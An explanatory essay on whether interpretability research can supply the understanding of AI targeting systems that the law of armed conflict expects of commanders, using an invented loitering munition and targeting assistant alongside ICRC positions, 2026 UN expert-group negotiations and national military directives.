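# Can interpretability research give commanders the understanding of AI weapons that the law expects?

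## AI in targeting and what it means to understand a system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and identify possible targets, to sort intelligence about them and, in some weapons, to trigger the strike. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to judge whether it is lawful. To do this, they need some idea of what the weapon will do. For older weapons, they can get this from design documents, trials and experience. These sources are less informative for much current AI, because it learns its behaviour from data and even its developers cannot fully explain why it produces a given output. Interpretability research, which examines trained models to find out how they work, is one proposed remedy.

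An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A decision support system informs a human decision, for example by proposing targets, and applies no force itself. Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting IHL, counts even mines among them. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that found 154 existing systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the attack to a human operator. The autonomous weapons of that time generally ran on simple, hand-written rules. That is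 changing, and the ICRC's current position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among the trends that most worry the ICRC.

### From sensor data to a strike

A strike begins with data, such as drone video, a satellite image or an intercepted signal. Analysts or software interpret the data, for example by identifying a shape at a certain grid reference as a mobile radar. Staff officers check this interpretation against other sources, ask whether the object is a lawful target, estimate who else might be hurt and choose a weapon. A commander approves or refuses the attack. An operator launches the weapon and, where the design allows, watches it and can call it off. AI can enter at any of these steps. An autonomous weapon also changes their order, because it makes the final identification of the target and chooses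 when to strike after the last human decision.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint SIPRI and ICRC study by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, sets out three rules of IHL that apply to every attack. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and forbids them to direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids them to launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. All three rules require foresight because, according to the study, people can limit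 a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably foresee how it will function in the circumstances of use.

What a commander can foresee depends on other people's work. A developer chooses the training data and builds the model, and a tester measures what the model does in simulation and in field trials. A legal reviewer carries out the weapons review, the assessment a state makes before it fields a new weapon. The commander plans, decides on or orders the attack, and the operator runs the system. If something goes wrong, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers most of these roles. It is a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, where states discuss these weapons under a United Nations (UN) arms convention. The draft has provisions on legal review, realistic testing, training for the chain of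 command and for operators, and the investigation of incidents.

The developer can examine the model's internals but does not know where the weapon will fly. The commander knows the terrain, the weather and something about the enemy, but has probably never seen any of the training images.

### Two reference cases

Two invented systems make the problem concrete.

Case A is a loitering munition, a weapon that stays in the air over an area until it finds something to attack. A learned image model searches its camera feed for vehicles that carry air-defence radars. Anti-radar loitering munitions already exist, but the ones the ICRC described in 2019 home in on a pre-programmed radio-frequency signature. The munition in case A recognises vehicles by their appearance, so it could also find one whose radar is switched off. The commander sets the class of target, the search area and the time window,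 but does not know which vehicle the munition will strike, or exactly where or when. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair recorded a reading in September 2026 that a system still meets the group's definition of an autonomous weapon if people name a category of targets and the system picks the objects within it. The munition in case A counts as an autonomous weapon on that reading.

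The target in case A, a military radar, is a military objective by nature, and its legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The main difficulties in case A are confirming that the object in the image is a radar vehicle and determining who is near it.

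Case B is an assistant built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It summarizes intelligence reports and proposes targets to a human staff, with a short written justification for each. It is a decision support system, a type of tool the ICRC excludes from its paper on autonomous weapons, but the people who act on its proposals are still bound by the same three rules. Its mistakes would differ from those of case A. It might leave a report out of a summary, merge two people with similar names into one, or produce a confident sentence that no source supports. A human decides whether to act on each proposal, but this helps only if that human can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Automation bias makes this harder, because people tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

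### Why nobody can look up a neural network's rules

A ship's close-in gun system, which shoots down missiles at short range, is the older kind of autonomous weapon. The ICRC describes the general form of an air-defence firing rule, in which the program fires if the sensors detect an incoming object moving within a certain range of speeds and on a specific trajectory. Engineers chose those limits and wrote them down, so a legal reviewer with access to the source code can read the rule, before or after an accident, and ask why the lower speed limit was set where it was. Readable rules do not make a weapon safe, however, and air-defence systems under human supervision have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could stop them.

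The image model in case A contains no such line. It is a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. An image enters as a grid of numbers, the brightness and colour of each pixel. A typical unit in the network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on if it is above zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that also comes from training. The next layer of units does the same with this layer's outputs. After many layers, the network produces a score, such as 0.94 for "radar vehicle".

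The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. Developers then feed in images that people have labelled. For each batch they calculate the loss L, a number that grows as the scores depart from the correct labels, and they use calculus to work out how L would change if each weight were slightly larger. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

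where η sets the size of the step. The procedure runs over the whole collection of images many times. When results on a separate set of images stop improving, the developers freeze the weights and install the model. (Some systems go on learning in use, which adds a further layer of unpredictability. Case A assumes frozen weights.)

Nobody writes a rule for recognising a radar. Training produces a file of perhaps millions of weights, and a single weight may play a part in scoring trucks, trees and shadows alike. The developer can print out every number and still be unable to say what in the image determines the score. It may be the antenna, or something that merely tended to appear alongside radar vehicles in the training images. The ICRC gives the example of a model trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which might recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or might label a chair as a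 cat. A munition whose training images mostly showed radars parked on prepared earth could have the same flaw. An autonomous weapon's target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that causes it to treat something as a target. In the gun system that profile is a few lines of code, whereas in case A it exists only as weights.

Developers train the language model in case B in much the same way, but on different data. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text from the fragments before it, over an enormous quantity of writing, and further training then steers it towards useful answers. If a user asks for the reasons behind a proposal, the model will give some. However, it generates them through the same text prediction that produced the proposal, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how the proposal arose.

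*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) points out that small changes to a neural network's input can cause chaotic changes in its output, that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour, and that nobody can test it under all conditions. The ICRC makes the last point about autonomous systems in general, including hand-coded ones, because the world presents more situations than any test programme can cover. But with hand-coded software, engineers can use the written rules to reason about a situation that nobody tested. With a neural network's test results, they can do so only by making a further assumption about how the untested situation resembles the tested ones.

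### Four properties a system can have

Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability are separate properties, though people often treat them as one. The experts' draft contained none of these words in December 2025, but by July 2026 it contained all four, in a paragraph that the ICRC reads as imposing requirements on how these weapons function.

Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. Reliability is how consistently it performs as intended, usually stated as a failure rate. An anti-radar munition that always detects the right signal and always detonates on it is highly reliable, but its user still cannot predict which radar it will hit or whether there are civilians nearby. The 0.94 in case A is the network's output for one image, not a measure of the model's reliability. Only testing can show how often images with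 that score contain a radar vehicle.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, software and human decisions led to an outcome. In case A, this requires the camera frames, the model version and the commander's order. In case B, it requires the reports the assistant was given, the exact text it produced and the name of whoever approved the proposal. An investigator can have all these records and still be unable to explain the system's output, such as why the network gave the frame the 0.94 recorded in the log.

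Explainability is the ability to give a person reasons for an output that are both intelligible and true of the system. A printout of the weights is accurate but unintelligible, while a fluent justification like the one in case B may be false. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) combines explainability with predictability, so that AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) says that what counts as an adequate explanation is deeply contested in both philosophy and law.

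Governments do not agree on the vocabulary either. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the September session, the chair acknowledged that some delegations thought terms in the paragraph under discussion were not agreed in IHL and could be interpreted in different ways. He had added clarifications to address their concerns. He had also made what he called a small amendment. Because an understanding is difficult to ensure, the text would now ensure that "it can be understood". The amendment may matter more than he suggested, because a system can be understandable even if the commander using it does not understand it.

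The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later United Nations transcript. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the convention's member states failed in November to agree on negotiating a treaty, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. The member states gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

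### Functional and mechanistic understanding

The word "understand" can refer to two kinds of knowledge, and a person can have either without the other. Functional understanding is knowing what a system does, under which conditions, and how it fails. Mechanistic understanding is knowing which internal computations produce that behaviour, or which moving parts do so in a simpler device.

The ICRC uses the anti-personnel landmine to distinguish knowledge of a weapon's process from knowledge of its outcome. The mechanism is simple, since anything above a certain weight sets the mine off. But the person who lays it cannot predict what it will do in a particular field over the following year, because that depends on who walks there. The ICRC notes that this lack of knowledge about outcomes had severe consequences for civilians.

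For the reverse, suppose testers have flown the model from case A over thousands of scenes and found that it reliably picks out radar vehicles in open desert by day but misses many under camouflage netting. They know a good deal about what the model does but nothing about how it does it. The ICRC has an analogy for this too, comparing systems that learn by trial and error to a drop of water that lands on an unknown mountain. The drop will end up in the lake below, but nobody can say by what route.

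A commander who plans a daytime attack in open desert may need no more understanding of the system than the testers have. Under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those of training and testing, somebody must judge which differences matter. The main argument for also wanting mechanistic understanding is that it would help a great deal with this judgment, for example by showing whether the score depends on the antenna or on the ground beneath it. One counterargument is that commanders already rely on things whose inner workings nobody can explain, including their own soldiers. Another is that, as the mine shows, knowing a mechanism may help little.

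The legal texts do not settle which kind of understanding is required. In the summary of its position paper, the ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained", but the recommendation in the body of the paper applies that test only to the weapons' effects. Under the second wording, good knowledge of a weapon's behaviour might be enough, while the first seems to require some knowledge of its internal workings as well. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens with the related question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating, as the rule of distinction requires, if nobody can explain its outcome. It is also unclear who, from the developer to the investigator, needs this understanding, and whether current methods can supply it.

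## What the law of armed conflict requires a commander to know

Any duty on commanders to understand their weapons would follow from the rules on attacks, since the treaties on the conduct of hostilities do not state one explicitly. The most important of these rules are in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol, but the ICRC regards the main rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The United States accepts the core of these rules as customary law.

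The rules govern attacks, so it matters when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The munition in case A may circle for an hour before it strikes. If the attack began only when the munition picked out a vehicle, no human would be making a judgment at that moment. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ, but argues that each engagement is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It cites the mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which several of the usual rules on attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

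The ICRC thinks a commander has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the search area and at any time while it is active, and has to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. It thinks commanders can do this only if they place strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

### Aiming a weapon and containing its effects: Article 51(4)

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one. The usual example of such a weapon is the V-2, a German rocket of the Second World War that could reach London but could not hit a chosen building there. The article also covers attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires, such as a contagious disease.

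To comply, a commander must be able to say what kind of object the weapon will strike and roughly how far the damage will spread. In case A, the commander might order an attack on air-defence radars, but the munition strikes whatever matches its target profile. If the model has learned to recognise the prepared earth on which radars usually park, the commander is in effect aiming the weapon at prepared earth. Nobody would notice while only radars parked on such ground, but if a building contractor levelled a plot nearby and left a lorry on it, the munition would strike the lorry.

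The commander does not need to know which radar the munition will hit. The ICRC says users of autonomous weapons generally do not know which target will be hit, but it does not conclude that all such weapons are unlawful. It would limit them to targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike, such as military radars. People mostly do not qualify because their status can change within seconds, and a soldier who is laying down a weapon to surrender may look much like one who is about to raise it to a sensor. In a working paper for the expert group's final session, the ICRC (2026) therefore proposed that a treaty ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and restrict the others to objects that are military objectives by nature.

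### Estimating civilian harm: Article 51(5)(b)

Under the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b), the lawfulness of an attack depends on the civilian harm that it "may be expected to cause". The test applies to what could be expected beforehand, so the harm that actually results does not determine whether the attack was lawful. The commander must therefore be able to anticipate what the weapon may hit, how likely it is to do so, and who is likely to be nearby.

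Some invented figures for case A show how much this depends on things outside the model. Suppose testers have found that the model recognises 90 per cent of the radar vehicles it sees and mistakes 0.5 per cent of civilian lorries for radar vehicles. If the munition surveys an area with 3 radar vehicles and 60 lorries, the average numbers of matches are:

radar vehicles: 3 × 0.90 = 2.7

lorries: 60 × 0.005 = 0.3

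About one match in ten is a lorry (0.3 out of 3.0). On a busier road with 600 lorries, the model's error rates are the same, but false matches rise to 3.0 out of 5.7, more than half of the total.

The testers supply the error rates, and the commander's intelligence staff supply the number of lorries. Somebody also needs a reason to believe that the local lorries resemble the ones in the tests. If many of them carry small cranes that the model confuses with antennas, the true error rate will be far higher than 0.5 per cent. Even a correct calculation does not decide whether the attack is lawful, because the Protocol does not say how many civilian deaths would be "excessive" for destroying a radar.

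Lawyers usually apply this rule to people near a genuine target. The law is less settled on whether harm from a foreseeable misidentification belongs in the same calculation or falls under the duty to verify the target, but the commander needs the same figures in either case.

In case B, the estimate of harm may depend on the assistant's work. If the summary leaves out a report that a family lives on the upper floor, the expected harm will look smaller than it is. The staff need some idea of how often the assistant leaves out reports like this, and what kinds.

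### Verifying the target and choosing the weapon: Article 57

Article 57 requires precautions in attack, including doing everything feasible to verify the target. When the United Kingdom and several other states joined the Protocol, they declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duty therefore depends on how much information is within reach. If the test report on the case A munition is on the staff's network and the attack is two days away, a planner who never opens it has probably not done everything feasible. A unit under fire might be justified in not reading it.

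In case A, nobody can verify the individual vehicle before launch. The staff can verify that the area contains radars of the right type and few similar vehicles, and they can find out whether the model tells the two apart. Knowledge of the model is therefore part of verifying the target. In case B, a planner can check a proposal directly against the original reports. But there may be hundreds of proposals, and a planner who does not know where the assistant tends to go wrong will not know which ones to check most carefully.

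The same article requires planners to take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. In case A, a planner therefore has to compare the munition with the alternatives, such as a guided missile whose operator watches the target until impact. An error rate for the munition alone is not enough, because a munition that misidentifies one lorry in 200 might still be safer than a tired crew with a poor video feed, or it might be a good deal worse.

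Attackers must also cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so a commander needs to know before launch whether anyone will still be able to call off the munition and what signs of a mistake the operator could see.

### The reasonable commander

Courts have judged commanders by what they could know when they acted. In 1944 Lothar Rendulic, a German general retreating through northern Norway, ordered his troops to evacuate and destroy the province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. In hindsight the destruction looked unnecessary, but an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in 1948 while convicting him of others. The judges asked whether he had considered the factors and possibilities before him and honestly judged the conditions as they appeared at the time.

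An honest but careless commander might pass that test. In 2003 a trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a more objective one when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps besieging Sarajevo, for a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. On proportionality, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the commander's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

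Neither standard requires a commander to study a neural network's weights, because a reasonable commander would learn nothing from them. But suppose the test report for case A includes a warning that the model often mistakes lorries with cranes for radars, and a commander who has not read the report launches the munition over a building site. A reasonably well-informed person would have known of the problem. If the developer found the fault and never passed it on, the commander may have a defence, and the failure lies with the state that issued the weapon. Uncomfortably, this means that an organisation that keeps its commanders badly informed also protects them from blame. Article 57 partly offsets this, because the duty to do everything feasible includes asking for missing information.

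The standard can also become more demanding as methods improve. If a developer could easily find out whether the model in case A relies on the antenna or on the ground, and could state the answer in a sentence, that answer would become part of the information reasonably available. A commander who ignored it would be harder to excuse than one who acts today without it.

### Whether this amounts to a duty to understand

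Lawyers generally agree that commanders must anticipate the effects of an attack, but disagree about whether this creates a duty to understand the weapon and how much commanders may take on trust.

The ICRC takes the strictest view. If a weapon prevents its user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the ICRC considers its use "tantamount to blind firing". Someone who cannot tell what a system will do cannot direct it at a specific military objective, as Article 51(4) requires. The ICRC attributes this problem to the weapon's design or performance, so it regards the weapon as indiscriminate by nature, however careful the user is.

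This argument is most convincing for weapons that keep learning after an attack begins. Learning changes the weapon's weights, so the results of earlier tests may no longer apply. The ICRC is also concerned about complex swarms, groups of machines that act together and may behave in ways nobody designed. Predictions about them would have to be probability distributions, and the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects on that basis. It concludes that such weapons, if they rely on machine learning, would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

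I don't think it matters much that the predictions are probabilities, because gunners work with probabilities too. They know the radius within which half of their shells will land, but not where any one shell will. But gunners have firing tables built on long experience, and nobody has a comparable table for a swarm, let alone one that would stay accurate while an enemy was trying to confuse the swarm.

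It is harder to say whether the ICRC's argument rules out Case A. Its weights are frozen, and testers may be able to predict its behaviour quite well even though nobody can explain its scores. The answer depends on the "or" in "understand, predict or explain". If a weapon is ruled out whenever users lack any one of these abilities, then most weapons that rely on a neural network are ruled out today, including accurate ones. But the ICRC's underlying concern is control over the weapon's effects. On that reading, a weapon is ruled out when nobody can predict its effects well enough, and explanations matter because they can improve the predictions.

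At the expert group's final session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the United States objected to an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system. Its delegate said that IHL contains no such norm, according to the United Nations machine transcript. That is correct as a description of the treaty texts. Utrecht University, which also spoke for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, gave the best answer in the United Nations record of the afternoon debate. Its delegate said that predictability is not a separate requirement in IHL, but that the duties on precautions and proportionality presume that attackers can foresee the effects of their attacks.

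The two positions are closer than they sound. The American delegate was willing to work with some of the disputed terms if the text tied them to distinction, proportionality and precautions. The United States even proposed wording under which states would use testing and evaluation to ensure, as appropriate, that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. It opposed a free-standing duty, under which a state could break the law by fielding a weapon that its forces do not understand, even if they never used it unlawfully. If the duty exists only as part of the rules on attack, the required knowledge varies with the attack. A commander who sends the case A munition over an empty desert needs to know much less about it than one who sends it over a town.

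William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer who specialises in weapons law, took a third position in June 2026. He holds that commanders may assume a weapon issued to them is lawful within its stated limits. This fits how armed forces divide work. Battery commanders, for example, do not repeat the safety trials on a shell. It also fits the reasonable commander standard, under which people may rely on information from competent colleagues.

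However, the assumption is only as reliable as the legal review behind it, and Ukraine's delegate remarked in the same debate that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedures at all. The commander must also be able to apply the limits set for the weapon. A commander can apply "daylight, open desert, no camouflage netting" but not "conditions similar to the training data", having never seen the training data. An attack with a lawful weapon can still be unlawful, so whatever the issuing authority has certified, the commander still has to verify the target and estimate the harm from the particular attack in its particular location.

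Together, Articles 51 and 57 best support a duty of functional understanding that depends on the attack. Planners and commanders must know enough about what the weapon does, and how it fails, to make the judgments that the articles require. They can get much of this knowledge from others, but they cannot assume that it exists when they have reason to doubt it. The articles do not require mechanistic understanding for its own sake.

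### The dispute over four words in Geneva

From 2024 the expert group tried to put part of this into words in a rolling text drafted by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. At the final session, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the return of the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" to the draft.

Pakistan's delegate made the fullest case for keeping predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the draft, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning debate. Under another paragraph of the draft, humans were to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that its use would comply with international humanitarian law. They can determine this only if the weapon is predictable, and their determination is meaningful only if the weapon is also reliable. Traceability and explainability are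 needed for the paragraphs on accountability and investigation, and nobody can add them after the weapon has operated.

This shows that the words have separate uses, but it gives explainability no role in the commander's decision. The British delegate wanted outputs to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using the system. The United Kingdom also thought "traceable" was close enough to "explainable" to be left out of the text. So even governments that accepted explainability wanted it for different people, an investigator in one case and a developer or user in the other.

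Russia objected that the terms were undefined. Its delegate still did not understand exactly what they meant or how states would apply them in practice, and offered to work on definitions. The objection has some force, and the British delegate agreed that the words have no distinct legal meaning. But "feasible" and "excessive" have no precise definition either, and commanders have applied them for decades. The lack of a definition is more a reason to write one than to leave the terms out.

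Turkey made a narrower complaint about the chair's decision to remove the word "adequate" as ambiguous. Its delegate warned that the remaining text could be taken to demand absolute predictability. The delegate said this was an unrealistic standard for learning systems and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, including one with a human operator. France, Australia, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom also supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Adding one seems right and would match the Protocol, which refers to expected harm and feasible precautions and does not require certainty.

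Utrecht University suggested keeping the substance of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability without using those terms. The draft already referred to anticipated effects, which covers predictability, and to testing, which covers much of reliability. The draft also required that people be able to understand the weapon's expected use and effects, which came close to explainability. Traceability was the least covered, so the university proposed adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned.

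The chair's revised draft of 3 September still contained the disputed concepts, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats revised the draft behind closed doors for nearly 15 hours on the final day. They removed both the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI.

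None of the four terms remained in the final report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted text as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. When the chair presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week, he said its risk measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons, in different circumstances, "can be understood". The quotation comes from a machine transcript of his spoken summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, so it may not match the report exactly. The phrase is close to the wording the United States had proposed.

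The deletions leave existing law in place, so Articles 51 and 57 still require whatever foresight they required before. The report only lists elements for a possible instrument. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey joined the consensus on the stated understanding that the report creates no new obligations and leaves existing ones unchanged. But a government that wants to deny a separate duty of explainability can now point out that states discussed the word at length and then removed it.

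Before the CCW's Review Conference in November, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were voting members of the convention, which has 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, and its members failed to agree at the conference to negotiate a treaty. Magnus Løvold, whose organisation Lex International advocates a treaty, followed the last night of the talks. He reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a text on the screen at about two in the morning still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, he writes, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

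ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. For at least the next two years, commanders will have to rely on the 1977 rules and their own governments' directives to work out what they need to know.

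### Criminal liability

A commander can break these rules without committing a crime. The state is responsible for the breach, but a court can convict an individual only if that person had the required state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime if the person launched it intentionally, knowing it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who had no idea what the munition in case A would do probably lacked that knowledge.

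The judges in the Galić case set a lower threshold for attacks on civilians. They held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but not negligently. By that standard, a commander who knew that nobody had tested the munition near a town, saw the danger and launched it there anyway might be guilty, while one who never thought to ask whether it had been tested might not be.

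Command responsibility may offer another route. Under this doctrine, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than actual knowledge. Some writers would extend the doctrine to autonomous weapons by analogy, since a commander may have more control over a machine than over a soldier.

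Command responsibility is hard to apply to a munition because the doctrine depends on a crime by a subordinate. A munition has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime, and nobody can punish it. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. As the law stands, command responsibility covers crimes by the people around the machine. If an operator recklessly launches the case A munition at a busy road, and the commander had reports of earlier launches like it and did nothing, the commander may be liable for the operator's crime. The commander would not be liable under this doctrine if the operator made an innocent mistake, because there would be no underlying crime.

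Turkey's delegate told the expert group that it remains unsettled how individual criminal responsibility applies when a system selects and engages a target without human intervention. The chair replied that the draft contained terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability because of this difficulty. To convict anyone, a prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew about the weapon and what the weapon did after launch. The main evidence of what the weapon did would be the kind of operational log that Utrecht University wanted states to keep.

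## What military directives and doctrine add

Articles 51 and 57 leave commanders to infer how much they must know about a weapon. Armed forces give their own people more explicit requirements in directives, which work as standing orders inside a defence ministry, and in doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight. Several of these texts require somebody to understand the system, but they mostly assign that duty to the organisation that trains commanders. The commanders' own duty is to stay within limits that others have set.

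### The American directive

The most detailed public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. It is best known for requiring designers to make weapons that let users apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate".

The directive requires the heads of the armed services and certain agencies to establish training, tactics and doctrine, and review them periodically, so that commanders and operators "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy. They must have this understanding under realistic operational conditions, including whatever an adversary might do. The directive does not specify the degree of understanding required. Functional understanding is the better reading because the directive prescribes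 training courses and tactical manuals as the means of providing it, although "functioning" could suggest mechanistic understanding. In case A, a commander would need to know where the munition works, where it misses vehicles and whether it might attack a decoy.

If a commander lacks this knowledge because the training was poor, the service has failed in its duty. Commanders and others who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or field, must also use each system in line with its design, testing, certification, operator training and doctrine. The services must certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, but the directive has no matching requirement for commanders.

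Designers must provide an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and data they choose must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to an extent that suits the consequences of a failure. "Explainable by" means that somebody in the organisation must be able to explain the technology and data, but it does not guarantee that the commander will hear the explanation.

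Testers have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated against an adaptive enemy and stays within the intended time and area. The directive sets no numerical threshold. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission.

The munition in case A would also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not count a general class of targets, such as one model of tank, as a specific target group, so a weapon that searches for such a class is autonomous. The exemptions for defending bases, ships and vehicles would not cover this munition. Before fielding, the officials must verify that operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine and use them to understand the system. The deputy secretary can waive this review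 when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the services' own duty to train.

All this binds people inside the department. It is policy, however, and the secretary can rewrite it.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it does not appear to cover the assistant in case B. The department's five AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020 and reprinted in the directive, do apply to such software. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" behind an AI capability. This requires more than the directive's rule because it includes how developers built the system. But the "relevant personnel" might all be engineers. The principle's name is also confusing, because traceability usually refers to records, while the principle is equally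 about what people understand.

### Britain, NATO and other states

The British equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, though it covers AI throughout defence and so applies to both reference cases. Part 1 is a directive that defence staff must follow. One of its five principles, which the ministry set out in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), is "understanding". Relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers must build in the means for that understanding.

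The 2022 statement says that the knowledge a person needs depends on their role. It also says that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, and that the ministry should be able to audit either the systems or their outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for them. Auditing outputs does not require mechanistic understanding. For users, *Principles into Practice*, a training site made with the British defence laboratory, describes JSP 936 as requiring suitably qualified and experienced staff who understand a system's behaviours and limitations.

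Each major organisation in Britain's Ministry of Defence now also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the principles, according to the UK Defence Journal's account of the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for AI in 2021. One of them, "explainability and traceability", commits allies to AI applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods and procedures. Like the phrase "can be understood" in the Geneva text, it does not specify who should be able to understand them. The principles are a political commitment, and each ally decides how to turn them into orders.

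The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is not legally binding either, but its wording is the most useful of all these texts. Under it, states should train the personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they sufficiently understand its capabilities and limitations to make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Those who approve its use include commanders, and they understand a system "sufficiently" if they can make the judgment required of them. The declaration covers military AI generally, so it would also apply to the assistant in case B. It comes close to the functional duty that Articles 51 and 57 support.

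Public texts from outside NATO are less specific about the commander. In 2019 Australia told the UN expert group about a "system of control" that runs from legal review, design and testing, through training, to rules of engagement and targeting procedures. China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for weapons to remain under human control and for operators to receive necessary training. Both are diplomatic papers and do not bind either country's forces.

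### How armed forces divide the knowledge

None of these documents requires one person to know everything. Engineers and test crews find out under what conditions the equipment works, a certifying authority accepts their evidence, and instructors teach the results. A concept-of-use document then states what the system is for, where and against what it may be used, and under which limits. The unit may receive the results of hundreds of trials as a page of limits on range, altitude and weather.

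Commanders can reasonably rely on that page if the weapon they receive behaves like the one the testers examined, and if they can tell whether they are within the limits. They also need a reliable way to learn of faults found in other units. A missile usually meets these conditions. The crew can measure range and temperature, and physics supports judgments about untested values. For example, a motor that has fired reliably at −20°C and at 40°C will very probably fire at 10°C.

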